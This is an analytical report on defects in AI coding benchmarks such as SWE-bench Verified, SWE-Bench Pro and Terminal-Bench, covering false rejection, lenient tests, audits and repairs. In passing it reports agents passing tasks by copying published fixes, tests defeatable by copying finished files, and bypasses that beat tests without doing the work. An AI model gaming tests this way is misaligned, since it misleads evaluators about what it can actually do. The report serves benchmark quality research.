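In one of those unsolved tasks, pylint-4661, a user asks for pylint to store its data under `~/.local/share`, following a standard described in the issue, instead of in its own folder in the home directory. The original test requires the cache directory, so a patch that follows the issue literally fails. All 30 patches failed this test and passed the relaxed one. In another task, django-11790, a form field should limit the length of a username. The original test requires the limit to be the number 255, so it rejects a patch that stores the text "255", although both produce the same web page.

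Loosening a test lets more patches pass even if the test was fair. For comparison with the 61%, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the patches that had failed, 29% now passed, most of them on five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the removed requirement had covered. When the model was free to leave the tests alone and didn't see the judges' findings, it changed none of the 79 unflagged tasks. Under the same conditions, 49% of the failed patches on flagged tasks passed.

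The second comparison is not fully independent, because the model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges. The forced comparison is more useful as a correction. If every correct patch passes the relaxed tests and wrong patches pass 29% of the time, then the share c of failed patches that are correct satisfies c + 0.29(1 − c) = 0.61, so c is about 45%, or some 985 patches.

These numbers give a rough estimate of the share of failures caused by task defects, which OpenAI's audit could not provide. The top 30 submissions failed 3,838 of their 15,000 attempts. The 1,331 patches that passed after relaxation are 35% of those failures, and the corrected figure of 985 is 26%. Both percentages cover only overly strict tests that the two judges flagged, so other defects would raise the share. Aggarwal and Hu treat their result as an upper bound on how many correct patches strict tests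 reject, because a relaxed test can be too loose. For example, their relaxed test for pylint-4661 would also accept a folder at `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

A small check by project maintainers found much less false rejection. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This may conflict less with the regrading result than it seems to. The maintainers were judging whether they would merge a patch, a higher standard than fixing the bug, and they accepted only about 68% of the human-written reference solutions. If a quarter of the 31 patches fixed the bug and the maintainers would merge 40% of those, they would be expected to accept about three, and in a sample this small they could have accepted only one by chance.

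### Wrong patches that pass

Several studies looked for the opposite error, false acceptance, by adding tests or reading the patches that had passed. Most of the rates they report are shares of passing patches, not of tasks.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests and ran them on the reference solution and the agents' patches. When the two behaved differently, two of the researchers examined the case. They found that 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (5.2%) had insufficient tests, and that 92 of the 584 passing patches on those tasks were wrong. One task requires a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in either of two inputs. The original test covers only the case where both inputs have missing values, so a patch that crashes when just one of them does can pass.

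They also found that the grading harness's log parser misidentified tests whose output ran over several lines. This had corrupted the list of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks (54%), but it seldom changed a grade. Correcting it exposed only 79 wrong patches across all the submissions. Together, the two corrections exposed 169 wrong patches that had passed and changed 11 of 45 leaderboard positions.

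*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarizes two other studies that found rates in the same range. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan and colleagues read 251 patches by one agent on SWE-bench and found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed. The other study, of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, found that 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong and had been let through by a flaw in the grading. Wang and colleagues identified one such flaw, according to Brand and Denain. The benchmark runs only the tests in files that the developers' pull request changed, so a patch can break something elsewhere and still pass.

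*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found more defects with a more aggressive method. It had language models write plausible but wrong versions of each reference solution, and then tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed (19.8%) and lowered the top score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Stronger tests can be too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that before its main evaluation, *SWE-ABS* inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 in which its new tests depended on particular behaviour of the reference solution, and revised or removed those tests. Some of the remaining tests are debatable too. In django-10973, the issue asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The new test supplies a password that isn't text, such as a whole number, and rejects 25 patches that don't convert it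 to text. The reference solution does convert it, but a reviewer who judges patches only against the issue might call the conversion an unstated requirement.

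## Different counts of defects in the 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Other counts for the same 731 public tasks range from 12% to 66%. The counts differ because auditors defined defects differently and required different amounts of evidence.

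Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent false rejection when they built *SWE-Bench Pro*. They took code changes from the history of 11 projects and, as in SWE-bench, graded agents with the developers' own tests. But writers prepared a new problem statement for each task instead of relying on the original issue text, and added a list of requirements based on the hidden tests. Where the tests call new functions or classes, the instruction is supposed to name them, so that an agent doesn't have to guess a name like `get_annotation`. Reviewers also dropped tests that were too broad or irrelevant to the task description. Deng and colleagues describe no similar check for tests that are too narrow, and relied on the requirements to state what those tests need.

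### OpenAI's audit of July 2026

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's audit of these tasks. An automated filter checked each task's instruction, tests, and models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks (39%) as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two separate ways.

In one review, agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, examined each task several times. They could run the tests and read the project's code, which helped them distinguish a real gap in the instruction from one that a developer could fill from nearby code. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five experienced software engineers assessed each task, starting from the instruction, the tests and the reference solution. They judged 249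 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

Most of the faults OpenAI lists cause false rejection: overly strict tests, underspecified instructions, and misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading instruction from OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. The instruction calls for one space where the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows it fails. OpenAI also counted low-coverage tests, which let incomplete solutions pass.

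The two reviews disagreed most about these low-coverage tests. On 9.4% of all tasks, this was the label the engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Excluding those tasks lowers the engineers' defect rate to 24.7% and the agents' to 23.3%, which narrows the gap from 6.7 percentage points to 1.4. These rates are approximate because a task with low-coverage tests may also have another defect. Their similarity also does not show that the two reviews flagged the same tasks. OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases.

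The engineers' most common label was not "not broken" for any of the 286 flagged tasks, yet they judged only 249 of them broken. OpenAI does not explain the other 37. The engineers also rated severity, so those tasks may have fallen below a severity cut-off that OpenAI does not state.

In both percentages, the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag count as sound. If 5% of those are also broken, the engineers' count rises to about 37% of the benchmark.

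Models can pass some tasks that the engineers judged broken. The best model at the time passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks and failed about 144. Even if all those failures were among the 249 tasks judged broken, the model still passed at least 105 of the 249.

### Two audits by language models

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had Claude Opus 4.7 read the files of all 731 tasks without running anything. They asked it to imagine giving only the instruction to five experienced developers, and to decide whether most of them could reliably write a solution that passes the tests. It found a major issue in 85 tasks (11.6%), where missing or contradictory information leaves developers almost unable to tell what to do. In another 142 (19.4%), the worst issue was minor, meaning that some developers would work out what the tests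 require, while others would choose a different reasonable interpretation and fail.

The two AI judges that Aggarwal and Hu used on SWE-bench Verified also rated these 731 tasks. They flagged 258 (35%) for tests that reject some reasonable correct fixes. Of these, 115 (16% of all 731) received the most severe rating, for tests that check how a fix is written instead of what it does.

These results are closer when compared at similar severity thresholds. If a defect is anything that makes some reasonable solutions fail, Wang and colleagues counted up to 227 defective tasks (31%), and Aggarwal and Hu counted 258. If only severe cases count, Wang and colleagues found 85, and Aggarwal and Hu found 115. The definitions still differ, because Wang and colleagues also counted broken environments and tests that are too lenient. Within either audit, including the less severe cases more than doubles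 the rate.

On held-out validation tasks, Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 65 of the 67 SWE-bench tasks that human annotators had found overly strict, but only 35 of 45 such tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-Bench Pro's longer instructions state more of what the tests check, which makes the remaining gaps harder to spot. Aggarwal and Hu also had no set of SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be sound, so they could not measure how often the judges flag sound tasks by mistake.

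Without that missing number, we can't tell whether the 35% is too high or too low. If the judges catch 78% of overly strict tests and wrongly flag a share f of the other tasks, the true rate r satisfies 0.78r + f(1 − r) = 0.35. If f is 4%, as measured on SWE-bench Verified, r is about 42%. If f is 15%, r is about 32%, and if f is 20%, r is about 26%.

### How Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired the benchmark

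Scale AI, which built SWE-Bench Pro, later revised it with Reflection AI, an AI developer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports several rounds of checks, which produced very different counts of defects.

An early automated audit flagged 387 tasks (53%) for problems such as instructions that did not match the tests. Engineers then revised flagged tasks until most passed a repeat of the audit. Dan and colleagues do not report how many of the 387 flags were correct, but their later figures suggest that many tasks needed no lasting change to their instructions. The revised benchmark removed 89 tasks and kept 642, of which 167 show an edit to the instruction. Edited and removed tasks total 256, so at least 131 of the 387 flagged tasks kept their original instruction, unless the final count leaves out some early edits.

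Two further audits flagged 200 tasks. The first, which Dan and colleagues call the artifact audit, flagged 161. A language model compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution, and a person reviewed its findings. The failure audit examined agents' failed runs and added 39. The total happens to equal the number of tasks that OpenAI's agents and researcher judged broken, but the audits' flags still needed checking.

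Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the 200 flagged tasks, about two hours per task. For each claim, they recorded whether it held fully, partly or not at all, and cited the line of the file that settled it. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, and 26 of those flags claimed that the instruction gave away the solution. The published counts imply that a flag held at least partly for 134 of the 200 tasks, or 67%. However, the counts are not fully consistent, because the three outcomes that Dan and colleagues list for the review add up to only 187 tasks.

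If a hidden test checked a behaviour that the instruction omitted, engineers added the behaviour to the instruction without describing how the reference solution achieves it. They did not loosen tests to fit an instruction. If the tests themselves were wrong, the engineers removed the task.

Dan and colleagues checked repaired instructions by blind re-implementation. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the edited instruction alone. The repair went into the new benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This catches faults that running the reference solution cannot. In the invented sales task, for example, an engineer who had only the instruction would probably not guess the unstated file name.

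A repaired task may still be defective even if one engineer re-implements it successfully. If its tests reject 30% of reasonable solutions, a single engineer still has a 70% chance of passing. A successful re-implementation also cannot show that the original instruction was defective. Showing that would require comparing the result with that of other engineers who worked from the unedited text, and Dan and colleagues report no such comparison.

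Before release, a final review made task-specific changes to another 340 tasks. In total, the project repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, which together make 480 of the original 731, or 66%.

### Which of the 480 tasks could excuse a failure

Dan and colleagues sort the 480 tasks by the defect that the main edit addressed. The last column below shows how many of these defects were first flagged and then confirmed by the engineers, as worked out from the paper's description of the review.

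| Defect | Effect | Repaired | Removed | Total | From a confirmed flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction never states | False rejection | 119 | 22 | 141 | 47 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | False rejection | 10 | 5 | 15 | 13 |
| Fault in the grading setup or environment | Mostly false rejection | 228 | 19 | 247 | 19 |
| Instruction gives away the solution | Task is too easy | 18 | 4 | 22 | 22 |
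| Tests are insufficient | False acceptance | 1 | 33 | 34 | 33 |
| Miscellaneous | No confirmed defect | 15 | 6 | 21 | 0 |
| Total | | 391 | 89 | 480 | 134 |

Without the 21 miscellaneous tasks and the 56 that are too easy to pass, which cannot excuse a failure, the count is 403 tasks, or 55% of the benchmark.

Of the 403 tasks, 223 had no change to their instruction or tests. Their only task-specific changes were to grading files, such as the scripts that start the tests and the software that reads their output. Many of these edits made a script run only the tests that count toward the grade, instead of the project's whole test suite. Excluding these tasks leaves 180, or about 25% of the benchmark.

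A stricter count includes only flagged defects that engineers then confirmed. This count is 79 tasks, or 11%: 47 with unstated requirements, 13 with contradictions and 19 with faults in grading or the environment.

| What counts as a defect | Tasks | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Any task-specific repair or removal | 480 | 66% |
| Only defects that can cause false rejection | 403 | 55% |
| The same, without tasks changed only in grading files | 180 | 25% |
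| The same, counting only confirmed flags | 79 | 11% |

Leaving out all 223 grading-file tasks probably makes the defect rate too low. Running a project's entire test suite could exhaust the memory or the time limit, causing a correct solution to fail. Dan and colleagues report that narrower scripts removed such failures in Go tasks. They don't report in how many of the 223 tasks a correct solution had ever failed, so the defect rate could be anywhere from 25% to 55%.

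The 25% may also include tasks that were already acceptable. The difference between 180 and 79 is the 101 instructions edited in the final review, 94 of them to add an unstated requirement. Most of these additions were short, such as an exact value or the order of a list. The engineers' rule was to state every new behaviour that the tests check, even if a competent developer could have inferred it, so some of the 94 additions may have been precautions.

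The 11%, on the other hand, is probably too low, because it leaves out every defect that the two audits missed. The final review found some clear defects that they had missed, including two contradictions between instructions and tests.

Sorting each task by its main edit can also hide a second defect. For example, some tasks in the insufficient tests category have tests that check incidental details instead of behaviour, and these may reject correct work. If all 34 tasks in that category rejected correct work, the 25% would rise to 29%.

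None of these counts includes faults in the grading code that all tasks share. One such fault affected a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. A correct solution has to update a sample configuration file that the hidden tests also change. The old grading software tried to apply the tests' version on top of the agent's edited file, failed, and gave the solution a 0. Such conflicts spoiled 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. Dan and colleagues fixed the shared code for every task, so this fix alone does not put a task among the 480.

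### Failed runs blamed on the task

For the failure audit, Dan and colleagues ran four agent configurations on every task: Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.6 in Codex, and each model in mini-swe-agent, a simpler scaffold. A language model then read the record of each run, the agent's code changes, the grading log and the hidden tests, and attributed each failure to the agent or to the task. It flagged the task if the tests had rejected a solution that fitted a reasonable reading of the instruction.

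The audit flagged 54 tasks, or 7.4% of the benchmark, including 39 that the artifact audit had missed. Dan and colleagues conclude that some defects show up only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution that fails the tests. The engineers had already revised some tasks, so the audit might have flagged more in the original set.

One flagged task comes from vuls, a program that looks for security weaknesses in installed software. The agent must add support for listing the applications on a Mac. The hidden test includes an application stored at `/System/Applications/Sample.app`, whose name the program cannot read from the usual fields. The test passes only if the program lists this application as `Sample`.

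The original instruction was to preserve names exactly as returned, trimming only whitespace. Two configurations fell back on the directory name, as instructed, and reported `Sample.app`. The reference solution removes the `.app` ending, a step missing from the instruction. Some other runs put an error message where the test requires an empty field, and no configuration passed.

The repaired instruction tells agents to use the directory name "with its .app extension removed" and to leave unreadable fields empty. All five systems that Dan and colleagues compared then solved the task, with the hidden test unchanged. The detail missing from the original instruction convincingly explains why the runs that reported `Sample.app` failed. The agents could not have seen that detail, because only the judge had access to the hidden test.

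In the failure audit, a judge decides what caused each failure, so the audit is a rough stand-in for agents' own claims. Dan and colleagues do not publish the number of failed runs or the share that the judge blamed on the task, so readers cannot calculate the audit's accuracy or the share of failures due to defects. The 54 are tasks, each of which can account for up to four failed runs.

They also don't report how many of the failure audit's flags were rejected. The 45 tasks with rejected flags come from both audits. The 26 leakage flags among them almost certainly came from the artifact audit, because a rejected solution is not evidence that an instruction gives too much away. If the other 19 all came from the failure audit, engineers would have upheld 35 of its 54 flags, or 65%. The true figure could be higher, since the artifact audit probably produced some of those 19, or lower, since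 the published outcomes omit 13 tasks and later reviews overturned several more flags. An upheld flag also shows only that the task had the defect, not that the defect made a run fail.

### Scores after the repairs

Dan and colleagues compared results before and after repairs to the instructions of 27 tasks. Before the repairs, every configuration failed the same 18 tasks, and the leading systems now all solve 15 of them. Each of the other nine had been passed by at least one configuration despite the gap in its instructions, so defects that engineers thought worth repairing did not always block every agent.

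The improvement is strong evidence that many of the missing details mattered, but weaker evidence of how often they mattered across the benchmark. The revised set has 167 edited instructions, and Dan and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 27. Some of the systems tested afterwards also differ from those tested before. Running the same system on both versions of each instruction would separate the effect of the repair from that of a stronger model.

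The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, now solves all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%). Each task has been solved by at least one system, so none is impossible. But a test can still reject some correct solutions while accepting others, and the systems may have seen the public fixes in training. The repairs also made some tasks easier by adding details that an agent would otherwise have had to find in the code.

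Tasks that models failed were much more likely to need changes to their instructions. Dan and colleagues selected 51 harder tasks, mainly because at least two of five model families had failed them. Reviewers later edited the instructions of 39 of these (76%) in the final review. Of all 642 tasks, 26% have edited instructions.

A separate repair, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* by Zheng and colleagues (2026), started from problems people had already reported. According to Aggarwal and Hu, it collected 119 tasks with such problems and revised 102, 75 of them because their tests were too narrow. The 102 revised tasks are 14% of the benchmark, but this is not a defect rate because Zheng and colleagues did not search the remaining tasks systematically. They checked their revisions with trial runs by models, whereas Dan and colleagues had engineers re-implement the solutions.

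Some agents had passed tasks by copying published fixes. After Zheng and colleagues blocked this, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. The 15 new passes are few compared with the 102 revised tasks. The model may already have been passing many of those tasks, just as the best models passed many of the tasks OpenAI judged broken. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of the 15.

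### Passing without meeting the requirements

The long lists of requirements were supposed to prevent false rejection. They also made it easier to see that an agent can skip many of the listed behaviours and still pass when the hidden tests don't check them.

The LessWrong post *swe bench pro is even worse* describes an early audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. Lenient tests were among the most common problems. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. The audit also found a test that requires a wrong answer. In a flipt task, a comparison called "is not one of" should return true for the number 3 and a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, but the test requires false because of a mistake in the developers' original code.

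In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents benefit from weak tests. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice on each of the 731 tasks, and 751 of the 1,462 runs passed. An AI agent then compared each passing solution with the instruction and wrote new tests for requirements that the solution seemed to break. It kept a test only if the reference solution passed it. A second agent rejected tests that checked for something the instruction did not require.

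At least one of the remaining tests failed in 219 of the 751 passing runs, or 29%. Treating those runs as failures would lower the model's success rate from 51.4% to 36.4%. Checking each test against the reference solution guards against tests with wrong answers, but a language model still decided what the instruction required. The 29% is a share of passing runs, so it cannot be compared directly with the 9.4% of tasks that OpenAI's engineers mainly labelled as having low-coverage tests.

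Dan and colleagues removed 33 tasks with insufficient tests and added one check to another task, but wrote no other tests. Unless those 34 tasks account for most of the incomplete solutions that Yao and colleagues found, some of the solutions behind the 99.4% score are probably incomplete too.

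## Unstated requirements, changed dependencies and tight limits in Terminal-Bench

Most of the defects in SWE-bench and its successors lie in hidden tests, so an agent never sees them while it works. Terminal-Bench also has faults that an agent can run into, such as a package that no longer installs or a program that runs out of memory. An agent has a better chance of correctly reporting these faults.

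The first version of Terminal-Bench had defective tasks. One, download-youtube, depended on YouTube, which kept changing its bot defences, so a working solution might fail the next day. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, give this as a reason for checking version 2.0 more carefully. People and language models reviewed each of its 89 tasks, and an agent tried to pass the tests by cheating. Human reviewers spent an average of about three hours on each task. Despite these checks, Buchanan and colleagues report that the public issue trackers had more than 50 open reports of defective tasks within months of the November 2025 release.

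### The 28 tasks that needed repair

Buchanan and colleagues concluded that 28 of the 89 tasks (31%) needed repair. They took 11 of these from an earlier repair of the benchmark by the AI developer Z.ai and 5 from other public reports, and found 14 through their own AI-assisted audit. Two tasks came from more than one source. The repaired benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, appeared in May 2026.

In 16 of the 28 tasks (57%), the instruction and the tests disagreed. Twelve tasks (43%) had drifted, and eight (29%) had environment faults, mainly too little memory, time or processing power. Eight tasks had both a mismatch and one of the other two faults. No drifted task had an environment fault, so 20 tasks, or 22% of the benchmark, had the kind of fault an agent might notice.

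The project's release note, Terminal-Bench (2026), lists nine drifted tasks instead of 12. It also gives a different account of query-optimize, a task about making a database query faster. According to Buchanan and colleagues, the hidden test required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instruction didn't mention. An agent that added an index to speed up the query would change the file and fail. According to the release note, the instruction specified PostgreSQL but the tests required Spark SQL, a different dialect of SQL. The task may have had both faults. But Buchanan and colleagues record changes to its instruction and time limit and none to its tests, which fits their account better than the release note's.

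In either account, an agent could see that its faster query worked and would have little reason to suspect the test. The pass rate on query-optimize fell from 50.0% to 43.3% after the repair, so the unstated requirement probably did not cause most of the earlier failures.

When an instruction and a test disagreed, Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution than added the missing requirement to the instruction. Z.ai had changed the instructions, as Dan and colleagues did in SWE-Bench Pro. Buchanan and colleagues object that this tells the agent part of the solution and makes the task easier than its author intended.

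### Why reading a task does not reveal drift

Terminal-Bench 2.0 supplied pre-built images, which fix the versions of the software inside them. But its tasks can also use the internet, and the packages, online services and web pages they depended on kept changing after the release. Buchanan and colleagues removed these dependencies where they could and pinned the rest to one version.

Drift can't be detected from a task's files alone, because a command that downloads a package looks the same before and after it stops working. An auditor who only reads the command would have to know the package's current state. When several cheaper language models audited all 89 tasks, they agreed poorly about which ones had drifted. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.21 to 0.41 for drift, compared with about 0.6 for both mismatches and environment faults.

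Re-running the reference solution avoids this problem. If it passed at release and now fails with the same files and resources, something outside the task has probably changed. Buchanan and colleagues report that every drifted task in their audit broke the reference solution. But they used this check to find drift, so they would probably have missed a change that broke other approaches and left the reference solution working.

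A failed reference run also doesn't show that agents can't solve the task. In five of the 12 drifted tasks, Buchanan and colleagues repaired only the reference solution. Agents passed four of these five tasks more than half the time before the repair, and none of the five pass rates rose afterwards. An agent writes its own solution and may never use the package that broke the reference solution. If an agent failed one of these tasks and blamed a broken environment, the audit's list would seem to support the claim, even though the defect had probably not caused the failure.

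### Memory limits, time limits and crashed runs

Task contributors had set the memory, time and processor limits from their own use, and some limits were too tight even for the reference solution or the tests. Buchanan and colleagues chose a margin of at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests need, so that a small fluctuation wouldn't make a correct solution fail but the difficulty would stay close to what the task's author intended. They chose not to tune the limits task by task, which would have taken many more runs and added another subjective choice.

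This rule protects solutions that use about as much memory as the reference solution, but a correct approach that needs three times as much can still fail. In Anthropic's comparison of resource settings, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of runs under the strictest setting to 0.5% with no limit, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. Almost 4 of those points came after the allowance reached three times the specified amount. Infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points over that range, so more than half of the successes added there did not come from preventing recorded crashes. With more memory, agents could install large packages or run heavy test suites that had not been usable before.

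Crashes also depend on who runs the benchmark. Anthropic at first enforced the allowances strictly, while the provider behind the official leaderboard tolerated short spikes. An agent could therefore be right that it ran out of memory on Anthropic's system, even though the same work would run without trouble on the provider's. The effect is smaller for less demanding tasks. Anthropic found that five times the memory raised SWE-bench scores by only 1.54 points.

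Some environment faults affect only one agent scaffold. Z.ai found that the task images lacked procps, a package of tools for inspecting running programs, and that the scaffold Claude Code crashed without it. An agent in another scaffold might never have noticed. Whether the missing package is a task defect depends on whether the image is supposed to support every scaffold. Buchanan and colleagues report that Z.ai's environment fixes, which covered all 89 tasks, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

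Running out of time is much more common than crashing. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of all failed runs ended at the time limit, though the share ranged from 18% with the Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% with Claude Code. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's baseline scaffold. When Buchanan and colleagues extended the limit to up to 32 times its original length, most of the gap disappeared. An agent that blames the time limit may be right that more time would have helped, even if the limit is not a defect.

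Before they analysed these failures, Buchanan and colleagues discarded about 27% of the runs because of infrastructure problems such as interrupted connections to a model provider, failed logins and crashed containers. An agent that keeps running long enough to report such a fault may be right that the environment stopped it, even though the task has no defect. Confirming or refuting that claim requires the record of the run, since an audit of the task files wouldn't show the fault.

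The maintainers have since loosened the limits much further. According to Terminal-Bench, every task in version 4.0 has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach, and the maintainers chose the other limits with Anthropic's method. They also repaired 19 tasks and removed 8. Their new version numbers distinguish repairs that require new runs, such as a changed instruction, from those that only require regrading old work, such as a changed test.

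### What the repairs changed

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents, each a combination of a model and a scaffold, on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1. Individual scores changed by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed. No agent moved more than three places, and Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.958.

*Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a results page from the data company Snorkel AI, lists scores for 14 agents before and after the benchmark was repaired. The repairs raised the agents' average score from 57.8% to 62.5%. Their failure rate therefore fell from 42.2% to 37.5%, a net reduction of about 11%. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, rising from 58.0% to 70.1%, which reduced its failures by 29%.

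These percentages are rough estimates of the share of failures caused by defects, because they come from new runs, they exclude any defects still present in version 2.1, and some repairs made tasks stricter, which offset part of the gain. Even so, 11% is far below the 31% of tasks that needed repair, because many defects blocked few attempts or none.

Grouping the 28 tasks by fault shows which repairs mattered. The pass rates below are averages of the per-task figures that Buchanan and colleagues report.

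| Fault | Tasks | Pass rate in 2.0 | Pass rate in 2.1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch only | 8 | 31.0% | 57.3% | +26.3 |
| Mismatch and environment fault | 4 | 17.5% | 46.5% | +29.0 |
| Mismatch and drift | 4 | 37.5% | 54.6% | +17.1 |
| Environment fault only | 4 | 35.8% | 40.8% | +5.0 |
| Drift only | 8 | 44.8% | 40.2% | −4.6 |
| All repaired tasks | 28 | 34.6% | 48.1% | +13.5 |

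All of the net improvement came from tasks with a mismatch between instruction and tests, which an agent usually cannot see. The 12 tasks that had only drifted or only had an environment fault had a combined pass rate of 41.8% before the repairs and 40.4% after. These groups are small, and almost half of the decline among the tasks that had only drifted came from overfull-hbox, where a faulty build had been letting wrong answers pass. Still, the pattern counts against agents that blame the environment, because the faults they were most likely to notice were mostly not the ones that made them fail.

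Five tasks account for about four fifths of the net gain. Agents passed each of them at most 15% of the time before the repairs and more than half the time afterward. All five had a mismatch, and Buchanan and colleagues conclude that agents had often been writing valid solutions that the tests rejected. Their conclusion is most convincing for polyglot-c-py, polyglot-rust-c and sam-cell-seg, where the repairs changed only the tests or the instruction. The other two, caffe-cifar-10 and torch-tensor-parallelism, also received more memory, which may explain part of their gain.

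On the 28 repaired tasks alone, the failure rate fell from 65.4% to 51.9%, so about a fifth of the failures disappeared. In an earlier summary, Buchanan and colleagues reported that 28.8% of the tokens (units of text) agents used in failed runs on these tasks went to work that was confirmed as solvable in version 2.1.

The two weakest agents, which had scored below 40% on version 2.0, scored slightly lower on version 2.1. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, so an agent that rarely solves hard tasks gains little from the repairs. It can also lose passes it got only because a test was too lenient.

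The effect of fixing the tasks depends on the scaffold as well as the model. GPT-5.4 mini fell from 37.8% to 36.9% in Terminus-2 but rose from 57.8% to 66.1% in Codex. Its Terminus-2 runs often ended at the time limit, and a fairer test doesn't help an agent that hasn't finished a solution. A defect in a task is therefore more likely to be the real cause of failure when the agent could otherwise have solved the task.

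Some of the benchmark's tests were too lenient. In fix-git, the agent has to recover lost changes to a website and merge them. The test checked only the files' contents, and the finished files were already in another folder, so an agent could pass by copying them. An informal audit with Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 15 of the 89 tasks for tests like this. The person who checked the flags rejected two and could not judge another three.

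### How often the automated auditor was right

Buchanan and colleagues compared the flags from their AI-assisted audit with the 28 tasks that the maintainers finally repaired. Of the tasks the audit flagged, 57.1% were repaired (precision), and it flagged 71.4% of the repaired tasks (recall). These percentages correspond to 35 flagged tasks, 20 of which were repaired. The other 15 were among the 61 tasks that the maintainers left alone, and the audit missed 8 repaired tasks.

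Buchanan and colleagues caution that these figures are not an independent test, because the same audit helped decide which tasks to repair. The audit had newly identified half of the 28 tasks, which probably makes the agreement look better than it would with an independently chosen list. But a flag on an unrepaired task may still be right, because the maintainers may have missed a defect or considered it too minor to repair. During the comparison, the auditors also could not search the web, where users had already reported some of the defects.

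The check on Harbor-Index is more independent. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin et al., 2026) describes how the team selected the collection's 82 hard tasks from 54 benchmarks. Of 6,627 initial tasks, the team kept the 1,311 on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of their runs. A language model then checked whether the instructions matched the tests and whether the difficulty was genuine, which left 307. Human reviewers still rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In four tasks from GAIA2, which is set in a simulated environment, the converted version never triggered the events that the grading software was waiting for, so every run timed out whatever the agent did.

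The 34 tasks Buchanan and colleagues audited were a random sample from an earlier draft of this collection. The auditor raised 14 flags, of which 12 were confirmed, for a precision of 86%. With so few flags, the margin of error is wide, from about 60% to 96%, so the auditor was not clearly more accurate here than on Terminal-Bench.

The Harbor-Index team also reviewed the unflagged tasks by hand and found three defects that the auditor had missed: a wrong reference answer, a grader that gave different results for the same work, and a question with two plausible answers. If these were in three separate tasks, the auditor found 12 of 15 defective tasks, or 80%. The team also found two bugs in shared grading code that affected 13 tasks. Some of those tasks were already flagged for other reasons, but if any were not, the auditor's true recall was lower.

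None of the three missed defects would be easy to find from the task files alone. Detecting a wrong reference answer takes subject knowledge, and detecting an inconsistent grader takes repeated runs. An agent in the middle of a task would have even less information.

### Tasks that no agent solved

A task that every agent fails is an obvious place to look for defects. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined records from the development of Terminal-Bench 3, in which agents had attempted 639 tasks. On 125 of these tasks, no agent had passed in an ordinary run, meaning one where it had not been told to cheat. The researchers put each of the 125 through a series of checks and gave it the first label that applied.

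| Label, in the order of the checks | Tasks | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Broken reference solution | 14 | The author's own solution fails |
| Limited by infrastructure | 8 | Infrastructure errors caused at least half of the ordinary failures |
| Passable only by a bypass | 4 | Saved evidence shows a way to defeat the tests without doing the task |
| Candidate for a valid unsolved task | 78 | The reference solution passed every time anyone ran it |
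| Undecided | 21 | No successful run of the reference solution is on record |

A score of zero can therefore have very different causes. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 ordinary runs ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent did any substantial work. Agents that blamed the environment for those failures would have been right. On iron-codex, agents failed all 33 runs, but the reference solution passes and infrastructure failures were not the main cause. The runs were also long, with a median of about 275,000 output tokens.

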